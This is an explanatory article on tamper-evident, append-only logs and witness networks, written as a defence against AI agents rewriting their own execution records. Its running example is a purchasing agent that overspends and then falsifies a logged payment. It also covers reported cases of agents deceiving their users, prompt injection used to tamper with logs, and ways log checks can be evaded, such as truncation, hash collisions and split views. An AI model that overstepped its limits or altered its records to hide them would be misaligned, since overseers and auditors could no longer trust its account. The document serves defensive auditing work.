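# Write-once records as a safeguard against AI agents rewriting their own history

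## Why an AI agent should not be the keeper of its own record

A write-once record is one in which writers can add new entries but cannot change old ones without others being able to tell. Financial firms, the issuers of website certificates and public blockchains have kept such records for years. The records are now also useful for AI agents, which take actions that somebody may later dispute or have to explain, and which often keep the only account of those actions.

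An AI agent is a language model connected to software through which it can act. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment service. A message or a timer starts the loop. The surrounding software, called the runtime or the harness, sends the model its instructions, the history so far and a list of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches its step limit.

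An agent's execution trace is the full sequence of inputs, outputs and actions in one run. Its entries include the user's messages, the model's intermediate reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the final reply. Display settings often hide part of the trace from the user. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident audit trails, counts as actions tool calls, approval decisions, requests that delegate work to another agent, and side effects such as a change to a database. It also places the harm in the sequence of steps rather than in any single step, so the order of the entries matters as much as their content.

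For example, a company lets a purchasing agent buy 100 units of a part at no more than $50 each, so at most $5,000 in all. The run leaves eight entries in the record.

| No. | Entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | The company sets the quantity and the price limit |
| 2 | Quote requested | The agent asks a supplier for a price |
| 3 | Quote received | The supplier answers |
| 4 | Approval requested | The agent asks a manager for permission to order |
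| 5 | Approval given | The manager agrees |
| 6 | Order placed | The agent sends the order |
| 7 | Payment | The agent pays the supplier $5,800 |
| 8 | Delivery | The goods arrive |

The $5,800 payment in entry 7, at $58 a unit, is $800 over the limit set in entry 1, though it would not look odd without that entry. If entry 7 read $4,800, or $48 a unit, no entry would show a breach. If the company also gave larger budgets to agents that stayed within their limits and withdrew agents that did not, the agent would benefit from recording the smaller number.

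### Who relies on the trace

Monitors read a trace while the agent is still working. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Investigators read the trace after something has gone wrong, and AISI treats their ability to understand what happened as a separate part of oversight. Auditors may read it months later, even if there was no incident, to check whether the run complied with a rule. For readers like these, Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

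Other agents also read the record. If one agent places orders and another pays for them, the second may pay based solely on an entry showing that a manager approved the purchase.

The agent also depends on its trace when it resumes interrupted work. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a hosted service in which the harness writes each event to a log as it happens. If the harness crashes, a fresh copy fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the purchasing agent crashes after entry 7 and that entry is missing, the restarted agent finds an order with no payment and may well pay again.

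### How the past comes to change

Some rewriting of an agent's history is routine. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long tasks exceed it. One common remedy is compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic points out that such choices about what to keep are irreversible, that they can lead to failures because nobody knows which details later steps will need, and that the original messages are recoverable only if something else stored them. The history the model works from therefore cannot double as the record of what it did, since a summary such as "paid the supplier as agreed" would be a good working note but useless as evidence.

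An agent can do more damage by mistake than by housekeeping. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that in April 2026 an agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. Crane, the founder, blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. The hosting service, Railway, let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. This is the founder's account, and it concerns business data, not an execution trace. But a trace stored on that volume would have been deleted too, and it would have been the best evidence of what had happened.

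A malicious instruction is a second way an agent can be led to alter its own record. Agents read web pages, emails and third-party add-ons, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should only read from instructions it should follow. An attacker who plants an instruction in that text can use the agent's permissions to harm its owner, and then has reason to erase the evidence. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents were poorly protected against this. In many of the systems they surveyed, the model, the tools and the file access all run at the same level of trust, and the log is usually a simple file that malicious add-ons can overwrite. When they tested four widely used open-source agents, an outside attacker successfully tampered with the logs of three.

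The purchasing agent illustrates the remaining route, in which an agent alters its trace because it benefits from the change. The evidence here is more reassuring than one might expect. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. The cases were collected in the first half of 2026, and 18 come from METR's own tests. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR's David Rein reported much the same in October, after a run of more serious incidents that included the hacking of other companies. Rein wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026)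 that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that the recent incidents left significant evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other telemetry.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. METR worked mostly from public reports and says it cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. An agent that erased its tracks well would also be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, however carefully it was compiled. AISI reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

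The case for taking the record away from the agent rests on how little prevents an agent with write access from altering it, and on how much oversight already depends on the logs, rather than on a long list of agents caught erasing their own misdeeds. Rein concludes that people who treat an AI system as a possible adversary should handle its transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and should protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure.

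### Hashes and signatures

The first step is to move the record out of the agent's reach, which ordinary access controls can largely do. But somebody else then holds the record, and a reader may have no more reason to trust the new keeper than to trust the agent. Two cryptographic tools reduce the need for trust by letting readers check more for themselves.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash. Changing $5,800 to $4,800 in entry 7 gives a completely different hash, with no hint of how small the edit was. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. A manager who copied down the 64 characters on the day of the payment can therefore check the entry a year later by computing the hash again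 and comparing the two.

The hash must be stored where whoever edits the entry cannot change it. If the hash is stored beside the entry, in a file the agent can write to, it protects nothing, because whoever edits the entry can compute a new hash and overwrite the old one.

A digital signature connects data to the holder of a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Software produces the signature from the private key and the data (in practice, usually the data's hash), and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, so a signature on the $5,800 entry does not match the $4,800 entry.

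A signature doesn't show whether the same key also signed something else. If the purchasing agent holds its own signing key, it can sign a $5,800 entry on Monday and a $4,800 entry on Tuesday, and both will pass the check. A signature alone also doesn't prove when an entry was signed, because the signer can write any date into the text. If the payment service instead signs a receipt for $5,800 with a key the agent has no access to, the agent cannot turn it into a valid receipt for $4,800. The agent could still delete the receipt, and a reader who did not know to expect one would see nothing wrong.

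### Four kinds of record that are easy to confuse

The terms "append-only", "immutable", "tamper-proof" and "on the blockchain" cover at least four different arrangements, though people use them almost interchangeably. The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask who could still change an entry after it is written.

An operating system can let a program add lines to a file but not overwrite or delete existing ones. Linux does this with an append-only file attribute, which an agent running as an ordinary user cannot get around. An administrator can remove the attribute, edit a recorded payment and restore the attribute, and the file itself will look untouched. An agent with administrator rights can do the same, and many people grant those rights for convenience. Opening a file in append mode sounds similar but is weaker, because it restricts only the program that chooses to use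 it, and another program can still overwrite the file.

Anthropic's hosted service offers comparable protection for a whole system. Its first version kept the log, the harness and the workspace in one container, a sealed-off environment on a server, so the log was lost when the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log out of the container. Its paper *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the log as an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result, from which a whole run can be reconstructed. The harness has one command for adding events and others for reading them back. This improves on keeping a file in the agent's own workspace, though Anthropic made the change mostly for practical reasons, such as recovering from crashes. Customers still have to trust Anthropic, which runs the service.

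**Write-once storage** prevents data from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. Companies use it for backups, so that an intruder who takes over a computer cannot destroy the copies too. A lock of this kind on Crane's backups should have stopped the deletion. At the strictest settings, even the customer's administrator cannot lift the lock early. The remaining risks are the operator of the storage service, anyone who can physically destroy or replace the disks, and, once the date has passed, anyone with ordinary permission to delete. An easier way for the agent to mislead readers is to leave the locked file alone, write a second one in which entry 7 reads $4,800, and direct them to that.

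A **tamper-evident log** makes changes to past entries detectable but does not prevent them. It links the hashes of its entries in a chain or a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes), so that one short value depends on every entry so far. The log's operator, or anyone else with write access to the storage, can still edit an entry. But the edit changes the short value, and a reader who kept the earlier value will find that the log no longer matches it. If no outsider kept that value, the operator can edit an entry, recompute everything that follows and hand over a log that looks consistent.

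A blockchain is a tamper-evident log copied across many computers, which follow a procedure to agree on what to add next. Changing past entries requires winning over or controlling enough of the participants. On a large public chain, this means roughly a majority of the computing power, or of the money that participants have pledged, which is very expensive. On a private chain whose computers all belong to one company, that company can decide to change the record. The protection therefore depends on who runs the computers. Many systems also put only a hash on the chain and keep the entries in an ordinary database. Someone can then still delete an entry from the database, and the chain will show that something was there but not what it was.

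The best of these arrangements depends on whom the reader of the record distrusts. *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain-based logging suit different trust models. A company that worries only about its own agent may need no more than a log on a separate machine that the agent can only append to. A supplier or regulator who doubts the company needs a record that the company could not have rewritten. The arrangements also work well together, since write-once storage keeps the entries from disappearing and a tamper-evident log lets outsiders check them.

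Several groups now call for such records for agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers future markets in which large numbers of agents trade and delegate work. It proposes a cryptographically secured, append-only ledger so that overseers can trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it. The ledger's entries would be hashed and chained "to ensure immutability", although this would only expose changes to readers who hold an earlier hash value, not prevent them. Participants at an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026 made auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They defined it as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, and made the organisations that deploy agents responsible for protecting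 the logs and making tampering evident.

Neither proposal settles what a particular record is worth to the person reading it. For the purchasing agent, that depends on four questions:

1. Can anyone change the past unnoticed, for instance by turning $5,800 into $4,800 after the fact?
2. Does everyone see the same past, or could the manager be looking at one version of entry 7 and the auditor at another?
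3. Did the record capture everything, or did the agent make a ninth move, such as a second payment, that never reached it?
4. Is what it captured true, so that $5,800 really is the sum that left the company's account?

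## Chaining entries so that a later change shows

Copying down a hash, as the manager did for entry 7, protects one entry. Doing the same for every entry would leave the manager with one hash per entry. A hash chain or a Merkle tree reduces them to one short value.

### The hash chain

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, E7 the text of entry 7, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value C0 and continues like this:

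```
C1 = H(C0 ‖ E1)
C2 = H(C1 ‖ E2)
...
C7 = H(C6 ‖ E7)
C8 = H(C7 ‖ E8)
```

For any entry n, Cn = H(Cn−1 ‖ En). C8 is only 32 bytes long, but it depends on all eight entries and their order.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, uses almost exactly this formula. It hashes the previous hash, a sequence number and the entry's content in a canonical encoding, which always writes the same content as the same bytes. Without this encoding, saving the same payment with its fields in a different order would set off a false alarm. The system's checking routine recomputes the chain from the start and reports whether the first break is a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash or an entry that doesn't match its own hash.

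Suppose someone changes the payment in entry 7 to $4,800 and changes nothing else. A reader who recomputes C7 gets a value different from the stored one. If the editor also replaces the stored C7, then C8 no longer matches, because it was computed from the old C7. If the editor then recomputes C8, the whole file is consistent again after two hash computations. A laptop could recompute the values for a million entries in seconds.

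Changing the newest entry is even easier. Until the goods arrive, entry 7 is the last in the file and no later hash depends on it, so the editor only has to change the sum and compute one new hash. Deleting the newest entries takes no computation at all. Ma and Tsudik named this the truncation attack, according to the survey of secure logging in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026). *BioFirewall* (2026), which presents a screening layer for AI agents that design genomes, explains that a chain alone cannot expose the attack because every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A log that has lost entries 7 and 8 therefore looks the same as one that never had more than six.

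This changes if someone stores an earlier chain value where the editor cannot reach it. The table compares checking the file alone with checking it against a copy of C6 or C8 kept elsewhere.

| What the editor does | File alone | Reader kept C6 | Reader kept C8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 7 only | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Changes entry 7, recomputes C7 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
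| Changes entry 7, recomputes C7 and C8 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Deletes entry 8 | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Raises the price limit in entry 1 to $60, recomputes everything | Missed | Detected | Detected |

A reader who saves the log's latest hash can later detect changes to any entry up to that point, but not to entries added afterward. The reader should also save the number of entries, to know where in a longer log to compare hashes. A signed statement of the log's size and latest hash is called a checkpoint.

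The frequency of checkpoints therefore matters. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which deals with agents that run in long loops, states that its guarantee does not cover the removal of entries added since the last checkpoint. Its design takes a checkpoint on every pass through the agent's loop. With a daily checkpoint, the purchasing agent's entire run could fall between two checkpoints, leaving all its entries unprotected from removal until the second.

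### Linked timestamps

Chaining entries is an older idea than Bitcoin or AI agents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to prove when a digital document had existed. They started from the laboratory notebook, which has sewn, numbered pages that a scientist fills in order, leaving none blank, so that nobody can easily slip in a page later. They looked for a way to get the same effect in a digital file from the data itself.

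In one timestamping scheme, a client sends a service the hash of a document, which keeps the document private. The service returns a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, the client's identity and the hash. The certificate also contains the time, client and hash from the previous request, plus a hash that depends on the requests before that. When the next request arrives, the service tells the first client who sent it. Anyone who doubts a timestamp can contact that next client and check whether its certificate contains the disputed hash. Someone who still has doubts can check with the client after that, or with earlier clients.

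Chaining makes it hard for even a dishonest timestamping service to lie about dates. The service cannot give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to contain data from requests that have not arrived. It cannot give the document a past date either, because clients already hold the certificates from that time, and fitting a new document among them would require a hash collision (two different inputs with the same hash). Haber and Stornetta left one attack open, in which the service invents a chain of false clients long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

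A challenger checking the chain can stop at a hash that has been printed where everybody can see it. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested printing hashes in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and has published its hashes in The New York Times. The paper that introduced Bitcoin cites the 1992 paper.

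If a trustworthy value appears only once in every N documents, a challenger may have to follow as many as N links in the chain to reach one. Bayer and colleagues cut this to about log2 N steps, or 20 for a million documents, by arranging the hashes in a tree.

### A Merkle tree over the eight entries

Ralph Merkle had described such trees in 1979 for a different purpose. To build one from the purchasing agent's run, the software hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.

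```
                        root
                /                  \
           h1-4                      h5-8
         /      \                  /      \
      h1-2      h3-4            h5-6      h7-8
      /  \      /  \            /  \      /  \
    h1    h2  h3    h4        h5    h6  h7    h8
```

The label h5-6 means the hash that covers entries 5 and 6, and the other labels follow the same pattern. The root depends on every entry, as C8 did in the chain, and it replaces C8 in the checkpoint.

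The advantage appears when an auditor wants to check only the payment. The auditor already holds the root from a checkpoint, and the company supplies entry 7 together with three hashes: h8, h5-6 and h1-4. These three make up the **inclusion proof**. The auditor hashes entry 7 to get h7 and works upwards:

```
h7-8 = H(h7 ‖ h8)
h5-8 = H(h5-6 ‖ h7-8)
root = H(h1-4 ‖ h5-8)
```

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the $5,800 payment is the seventh entry in that log, and the auditor has confirmed this without reading the other seven entries. If the company supplies a $4,800 entry instead, h7 changes, and the company would need to find other hashes that still led to the same root, which would require a collision somewhere along the path.

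Real systems also add a prefix before hashing, which the formulas above leave out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of website certificates, puts a byte of value 0 in front of each entry and a byte of value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without those bytes, somebody could join h7 and h8 into a 64-byte string and pass it off as an entry, because its hash would equal h7-8.

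The specification also covers trees whose size is not a power of two. The software splits the list at the largest power of two below its length, so a log of six entries splits into the first four and the last two, and its root is H(h1-4 ‖ h5-6).

That six-entry root is useful to the manager, who kept a checkpoint when the agent placed the order. There is a way to hide the overspending without touching the payment: raise the limit in entry 1 from $50 to $60, and $58 a unit looks fine. An inclusion proof for entry 7 would not expose this. The manager needs evidence that the eight-entry log still begins with the same six entries, and a **consistency proof** provides it. Here it consists of h5-6, h7-8 and h1-4, and the manager uses them to compute two roots:

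```
six-entry root   = H(h1-4 ‖ h5-6)
eight-entry root = H(h1-4 ‖ H(h5-6 ‖ h7-8))
```

Each result must match its checkpoint. The same h1-4 and h5-6 go into both calculations, so if both match, entries 1 to 6 are unchanged. If somebody had raised the limit, the new log would have a different h1-4, and no single value of h1-4 would produce both roots.

The manager can't tell whether anyone changed entry 7 before the second checkpoint, because the first checkpoint was made before entry 7 was written. Both roots would still match after such an edit.

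Software can do these checks every time it reads a log. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes a client program that stores the size and root of the latest log it has seen. It requires a consistency proof before accepting a newer log and an inclusion proof before accepting an entry, and it raises an alarm if either fails. The client can therefore detect the removal of anything it has already seen. Another client may still be following a different version of the log (a split view), which only a comparison of their checkpoints would reveal.

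### What the proofs cost

Every doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A million entries is just under 2 to the power of 20, so a proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof, at most | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 bytes |

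By Laurie and colleagues' formula, a consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the figure in the second column. Measurements from a working system match these sizes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a Merkle-tree log for agents that run on personal computers and measured inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries. The system handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action.

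Crosby and Wallach (2009) made the best-known comparison with hash chains in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They compared how much data an operator must send to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million. With a hash chain, the proof has to include every link between the event and the latest value, which is 40 million hashes on average. At 20 bytes a hash, a common length at the time, this comes to the 800 MB they report. Their tree needed about 3 KB, which is more than the 864 bytes in the table, partly because their proofs also contain the path to the newest event. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

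The tree makes checking practical, though given the same checkpoints it detects no tampering that a chain would miss. Crosby and Wallach treat this practicality as a security matter. They assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start, and an operator who knows that nobody will ever audit a particular checkpoint can freely alter the entries it covers. Every checkpoint therefore needs some chance of an audit, and random audits are very likely to expose regular tampering. At least one auditor must be honest, and whoever submits an entry must pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, before having a chance to collude with the operator.

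A hash chain is simpler than a tree and works just as well for a single run of eight entries. Crosby and Wallach accept that chains work at low volumes, or where every auditor already receives every event. A tree is worthwhile when one log holds the actions of many agents and each reader cares about only a few.

They also found a way to search a log without trusting the operator's search results. Each entry records the sum paid, or zero if it is not a payment. Each hash higher in the tree records the largest sum below it, and the hash covers that figure too. Suppose an auditor asks for all payments above $5,000 in a log of eight entries. The company returns entry 7 and, in place of the other entries, the hashes for entry 8, entries 5 and 6, and entries 1 to 4, each marked zero. The auditor can verify those zeros and conclude that the log contains no other payment above $5,000. The method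 works only if whoever wrote the entries labelled the sums correctly, and it covers only payments that were logged.

### Erasing keys as the log grows

Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be changed without detection. If the machine that writes the log is always connected to a trusted one, the simplest remedy is to send each entry there immediately. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) make this point in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, and designed their method for machines that connect only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes visits a bank terminal. Their list of possible uses includes "mobile computing agents" running on a hostile computer.

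The logging machine and the trusted machine begin with a shared secret key, here A1. For every entry, the logging machine computes a message authentication code, a short tag that only somebody with the key can produce or check. It then hashes the key to obtain the next one and permanently erases the old key. For entry 7, in slightly simplified form:

```
tag7 = MAC(A7, C7)
A8   = H(A7), then erase A7
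```

Suppose a malicious instruction on a supplier's web page gives an attacker control of the machine just after this step. The attacker finds seven entries, seven tags and the key A8. Changing the payment to $4,800 changes C7, so it requires a new tag made with A7. The attacker can't compute A7 from A8, because that would mean reversing the hash. The trusted machine still has A1, so it hashes A1 six times to get A7, checks the tag and finds that it doesn't match the changed entry.

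The attacker can still delete entry 7 but cannot forge a replacement. To finish a log properly, the machine writes a closing entry and then erases its last key, so the attacker cannot forge a convincing ending at an earlier point either. The trusted machine should treat a log that breaks off after entry 6 as suspect, though a crash might also cut a log short. An attacker who gets in before the machine has replaced A7 can rewrite entry 7.

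Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity. If an attacker takes over the machine at time t, entries from before t remain protected against undetected changes. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries from after t, because the machine will write whatever the attacker wants. The log may not show when t was, since a careful attacker could break in without leaving a trace and record a fake break-in hours later.

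This boundary is a bigger problem for AI agents than for the machines Schneier and Kelsey had in mind. Entries logged before an outside attacker takes over are safe. But an agent that benefits from recording a lower price may have had that incentive since entry 1, and if it also controls the program that holds the keys, no entry comes before the takeover. Erasing keys therefore helps when an instruction hijacks an honest agent halfway through a run, but not when the agent has controlled its logger from the start. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges the same limit in its own design.

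Another drawback of the shared key is that the trusted machine can compute every key from A1, so it could forge the tags as well as check them. A company can use the scheme to find out whether an intruder altered its records, but a supplier who distrusts the company gains little from it. Later schemes, such as the one in *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012), let anyone verify the log.

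### Three assumptions

All of this depends on a hash function for which nobody can find collisions. SHA-1 looked sound in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to produce collisions. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* predicts that SHA-256, still regarded as safe when the post appeared, will eventually fail too. Exploiting a collision usually requires preparing both texts in advance. An agent that writes its own entries is well placed to do this. It could compose a $5,800 version and a $4,800 version with the same hash, log the first and swap in the second later.

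Bayer and colleagues worked out how to keep old records verifiable after their hash function breaks. While the old method is still sound, the owner uses a stronger one to timestamp the document and its old certificate together. This corrected a mistake in the 1991 paper, which had proposed renewing the certificate alone. If the old hash function breaks, a different document may fit the old certificate, and renewing the certificate doesn't rule that document out. An operator moving a log to a new hash function therefore has to rehash the full entries, not just the old root.

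The second assumption is that the keys that sign checkpoints are safe from theft and mathematical attack. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, and both companies want everyone to move to those standards faster. The standards cover signatures and key exchange but do not replace SHA-256, so the signatures on checkpoints are the part of a log most in need of review. A forged signature would let an attacker issue a false checkpoint but would not change the hashes that readers already hold. Haber and Stornetta remarked in 1991 that the ordering in their chain did not depend on signatures.

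Finally, the verifier must hold an authentic checkpoint obtained from a source other than the party under suspicion. This is the easiest assumption for product makers to gloss over. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own systems. Zhang also acknowledges that the personal-computer log offers no protection against somebody with full control of the computer.

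### Testing a claim that a log is immutable

The cryptography in these products is rarely new. *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals the record of a whole agent run into one signed package, describes its signing methods as established prior art and traces its design to Haber and Stornetta, Schneier and Kelsey, and Crosby and Wallach. A buyer can usually take the hashing for granted and concentrate on who holds the records and the signing keys. The destructive tests below should be run on a copy of the log.

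1. Log in as an administrator, change an old entry, recompute every hash after it and run the vendor's integrity check. If the check passes, the log is only as trustworthy as its administrators. *BioFirewall* openly reports this limit in its current release, which can export its latest hash but does not run an outside store to keep it in.
2. Delete the last two entries and run the check again. If it passes, ask where the product stores the entry count and the latest hash.
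3. Find out who outside the operator holds earlier checkpoints, and whether a reader can get one without going through the operator. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives Amazon's CloudTrail as an example of a log with integrity checks that still require trust in Amazon, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute.
4. Ask how long a new entry waits before a checkpoint that covers it leaves the operator's control.
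5. Request an inclusion proof for one entry and a consistency proof between two checkpoints, and verify both with software the vendor did not write. A green "verified" badge on the vendor's own screen doesn't count.
6. Establish where the signing keys are and whether the agent can use them. If the vendor advertises forward security, check that the software really erases old keys, including any copies in backups.
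7. Ask how the vendor would replace a broken hash function, and whether that would include hashing the original entries again.
8. Make the agent's harness skip one action and record another that never happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 such omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, and a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

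## Publishing checkpoints so that everyone sees the same history

A checkpoint commits a log's operator to one version of the log's history, but only toward the reader who holds that checkpoint. An operator can still give two readers different checkpoints and maintain a separate history for each.

Suppose whoever runs the purchasing agent's log keeps two copies that differ only in entry 7. The manager, who watches the price limit, gets the copy showing a payment of $4,800, and the auditor, who will compare the log with the company's bank statement, gets the one showing $5,800. Neither sees any reason to question the copy they received. This is called a split view, or equivocation. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a June 2026 internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines it as a state in which a log service gives readers inconsistent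 proofs about what is recorded at a given position.

Let h7 be the hash of the $5,800 entry and g7 the hash of the $4,800 entry. The operator signs both of these roots:

```
auditor's root = H(h1-4 ‖ H(h5-6 ‖ H(h7 ‖ h8)))
manager's root = H(h1-4 ‖ H(h5-6 ‖ H(g7 ‖ h8)))
```

If the manager asks for an inclusion proof for the $4,800 payment, the operator sends h8, h5-6 and h1-4, and hashing the payment entry with them gives the manager's root. A consistency proof from the manager's old six-entry checkpoint also passes, because the first six entries are the same in both copies. The manager needs evidence from outside this copy to detect the false log, because an honest operator would have sent exactly the same data if the agent really had paid $4,800.

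*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that a reader's software accepts only logs that extend the one it saw before, so the operator has to keep serving the false version to the manager forever. Sending either reader the other's version even once would set off an alarm. The operator signed both roots, so the only excuse left would be that somebody had broken into the system.

### Comparing checkpoints

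The simplest remedy is for the manager and the auditor to compare checkpoints. If both logs have eight entries, the roots should be identical. If the auditor's log has grown to twelve, either reader can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two roots. If the first eight entries differ between the logs, the operator cannot produce that proof without a hash collision. Two different signed roots for the same log size are proof of misconduct that the readers can show to anyone.

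Engineers call this exchange gossip. It requires no trust in a third party, but the two readers must know about each other and have a channel that the operator does not control. In *Catena*, a paper on using Bitcoin against split views, Tomescu and Devadas object that gossip can be slow or never happen, because messages can be delayed indefinitely. They also cite a result that no system can rule out split views altogether without a trusted party who is online. Without one, the best a system can do is make a split permanent, so that readers can prove it once they do talk. This may be enough for an annual audit, but it is little use to a payment agent that releases money a second after reading an approval.

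### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that compares checkpoints before readers rely on them. It stores the last checkpoint it saw from a log, requires a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the new one, and countersigns the new one only if the proof is valid. Readers then reject any checkpoint without the countersignature. If an accounting firm has countersigned the eight-entry root with the $5,800 payment, it will refuse to countersign the other eight-entry root, and the manager's software will reject the false log immediately.

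A witness checks only that new entries are added to the log without changing earlier ones. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that witnesses do not read the entries, which is why one witness can serve almost any kind of log. Readers normally ask for several countersignatures, since a single witness may be dishonest or offline. Under *tlog cosignature*, a specification for the countersignature format, the reader's software checks for a quorum (a required number of countersignatures) before it trusts an inclusion proof.

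How many witnesses would have to collude depends on the quorum. Suppose readers require k countersignatures from a list of n witnesses, and d of the witnesses are dishonest. An honest witness signs one of the two histories and a dishonest one signs both. The most signatures the operator can collect across the two histories is therefore 2d + (n − d), or n + d. Fooling both readers takes k signatures on each history, so 2k in all:

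```
n + d ≥ 2k
    d ≥ 2k − n
```

Under a rule that requires five of eight witnesses to sign, two dishonest witnesses are enough to let the operator present a split view, with two conflicting histories. Niels Möller worked through this arithmetic on the mailing list of the logging project Sigsum and warned that it is easy to get wrong. He pointed out that five or six honest witnesses cannot prevent a split view under this rule, and that at least seven are needed. If the rule requires only half of the witnesses or fewer, the operator needs no accomplices, because it can show one history to half of the honest witnesses and the other history to the rest.

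Raising k makes a log more likely to stall, because n − k + 1 absent or unwilling witnesses can block it.

| Rule | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that block the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 of 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 4 |

Möller found that the number of honest witnesses needed to defeat both attacks is two-thirds of the total, rounded down, plus one. That means three of four, six of eight or seven of ten. With fewer than four witnesses, all of them must be honest.

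The formula counts the people who could conspire, who may be fewer than the keys on the list. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first ready-made production policy, which names three witnesses run by three companies. The companies share a parent, which Rudberg lists as a weakness. Another network consists of 15 small hardware devices looked after by trusted custodians around the world, but transparency.dev treats the devices as having one reputation behind them, that of TrustFabric, the Google team that operates the network. A buyer who reads "15 witnesses" should ask how many organisations would have to act dishonestly for the check to fail.

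#### Witnesses for agents

At least one system already applies this to AI agents. *The Agent Record* (2026) describes a registry that keeps a log for each of more than 600 agents and signs a checkpoint every five minutes, without using a blockchain. Witnesses publish their countersignatures in places where the registry cannot write. The draft is an individual proposal by a pseudonymous author. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, hosts it but has not endorsed it.

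The most useful part of the draft is its account of what went wrong. Outside reviewers found three flaws in how the first version handled witnesses:

- A witness seeing a log for the first time has nothing to compare it with, so its countersignature shows only that the registry signed. Somebody who deletes the witness's stored state, or renames the log, can bring this situation about on purpose.
- A witness that refuses a checkpoint publishes a record of the refusal. The record looked so much like a countersignature that software could count it as support.
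- A witness could check the registry's signature with a key that the registry had supplied in the same message, which proves nothing.

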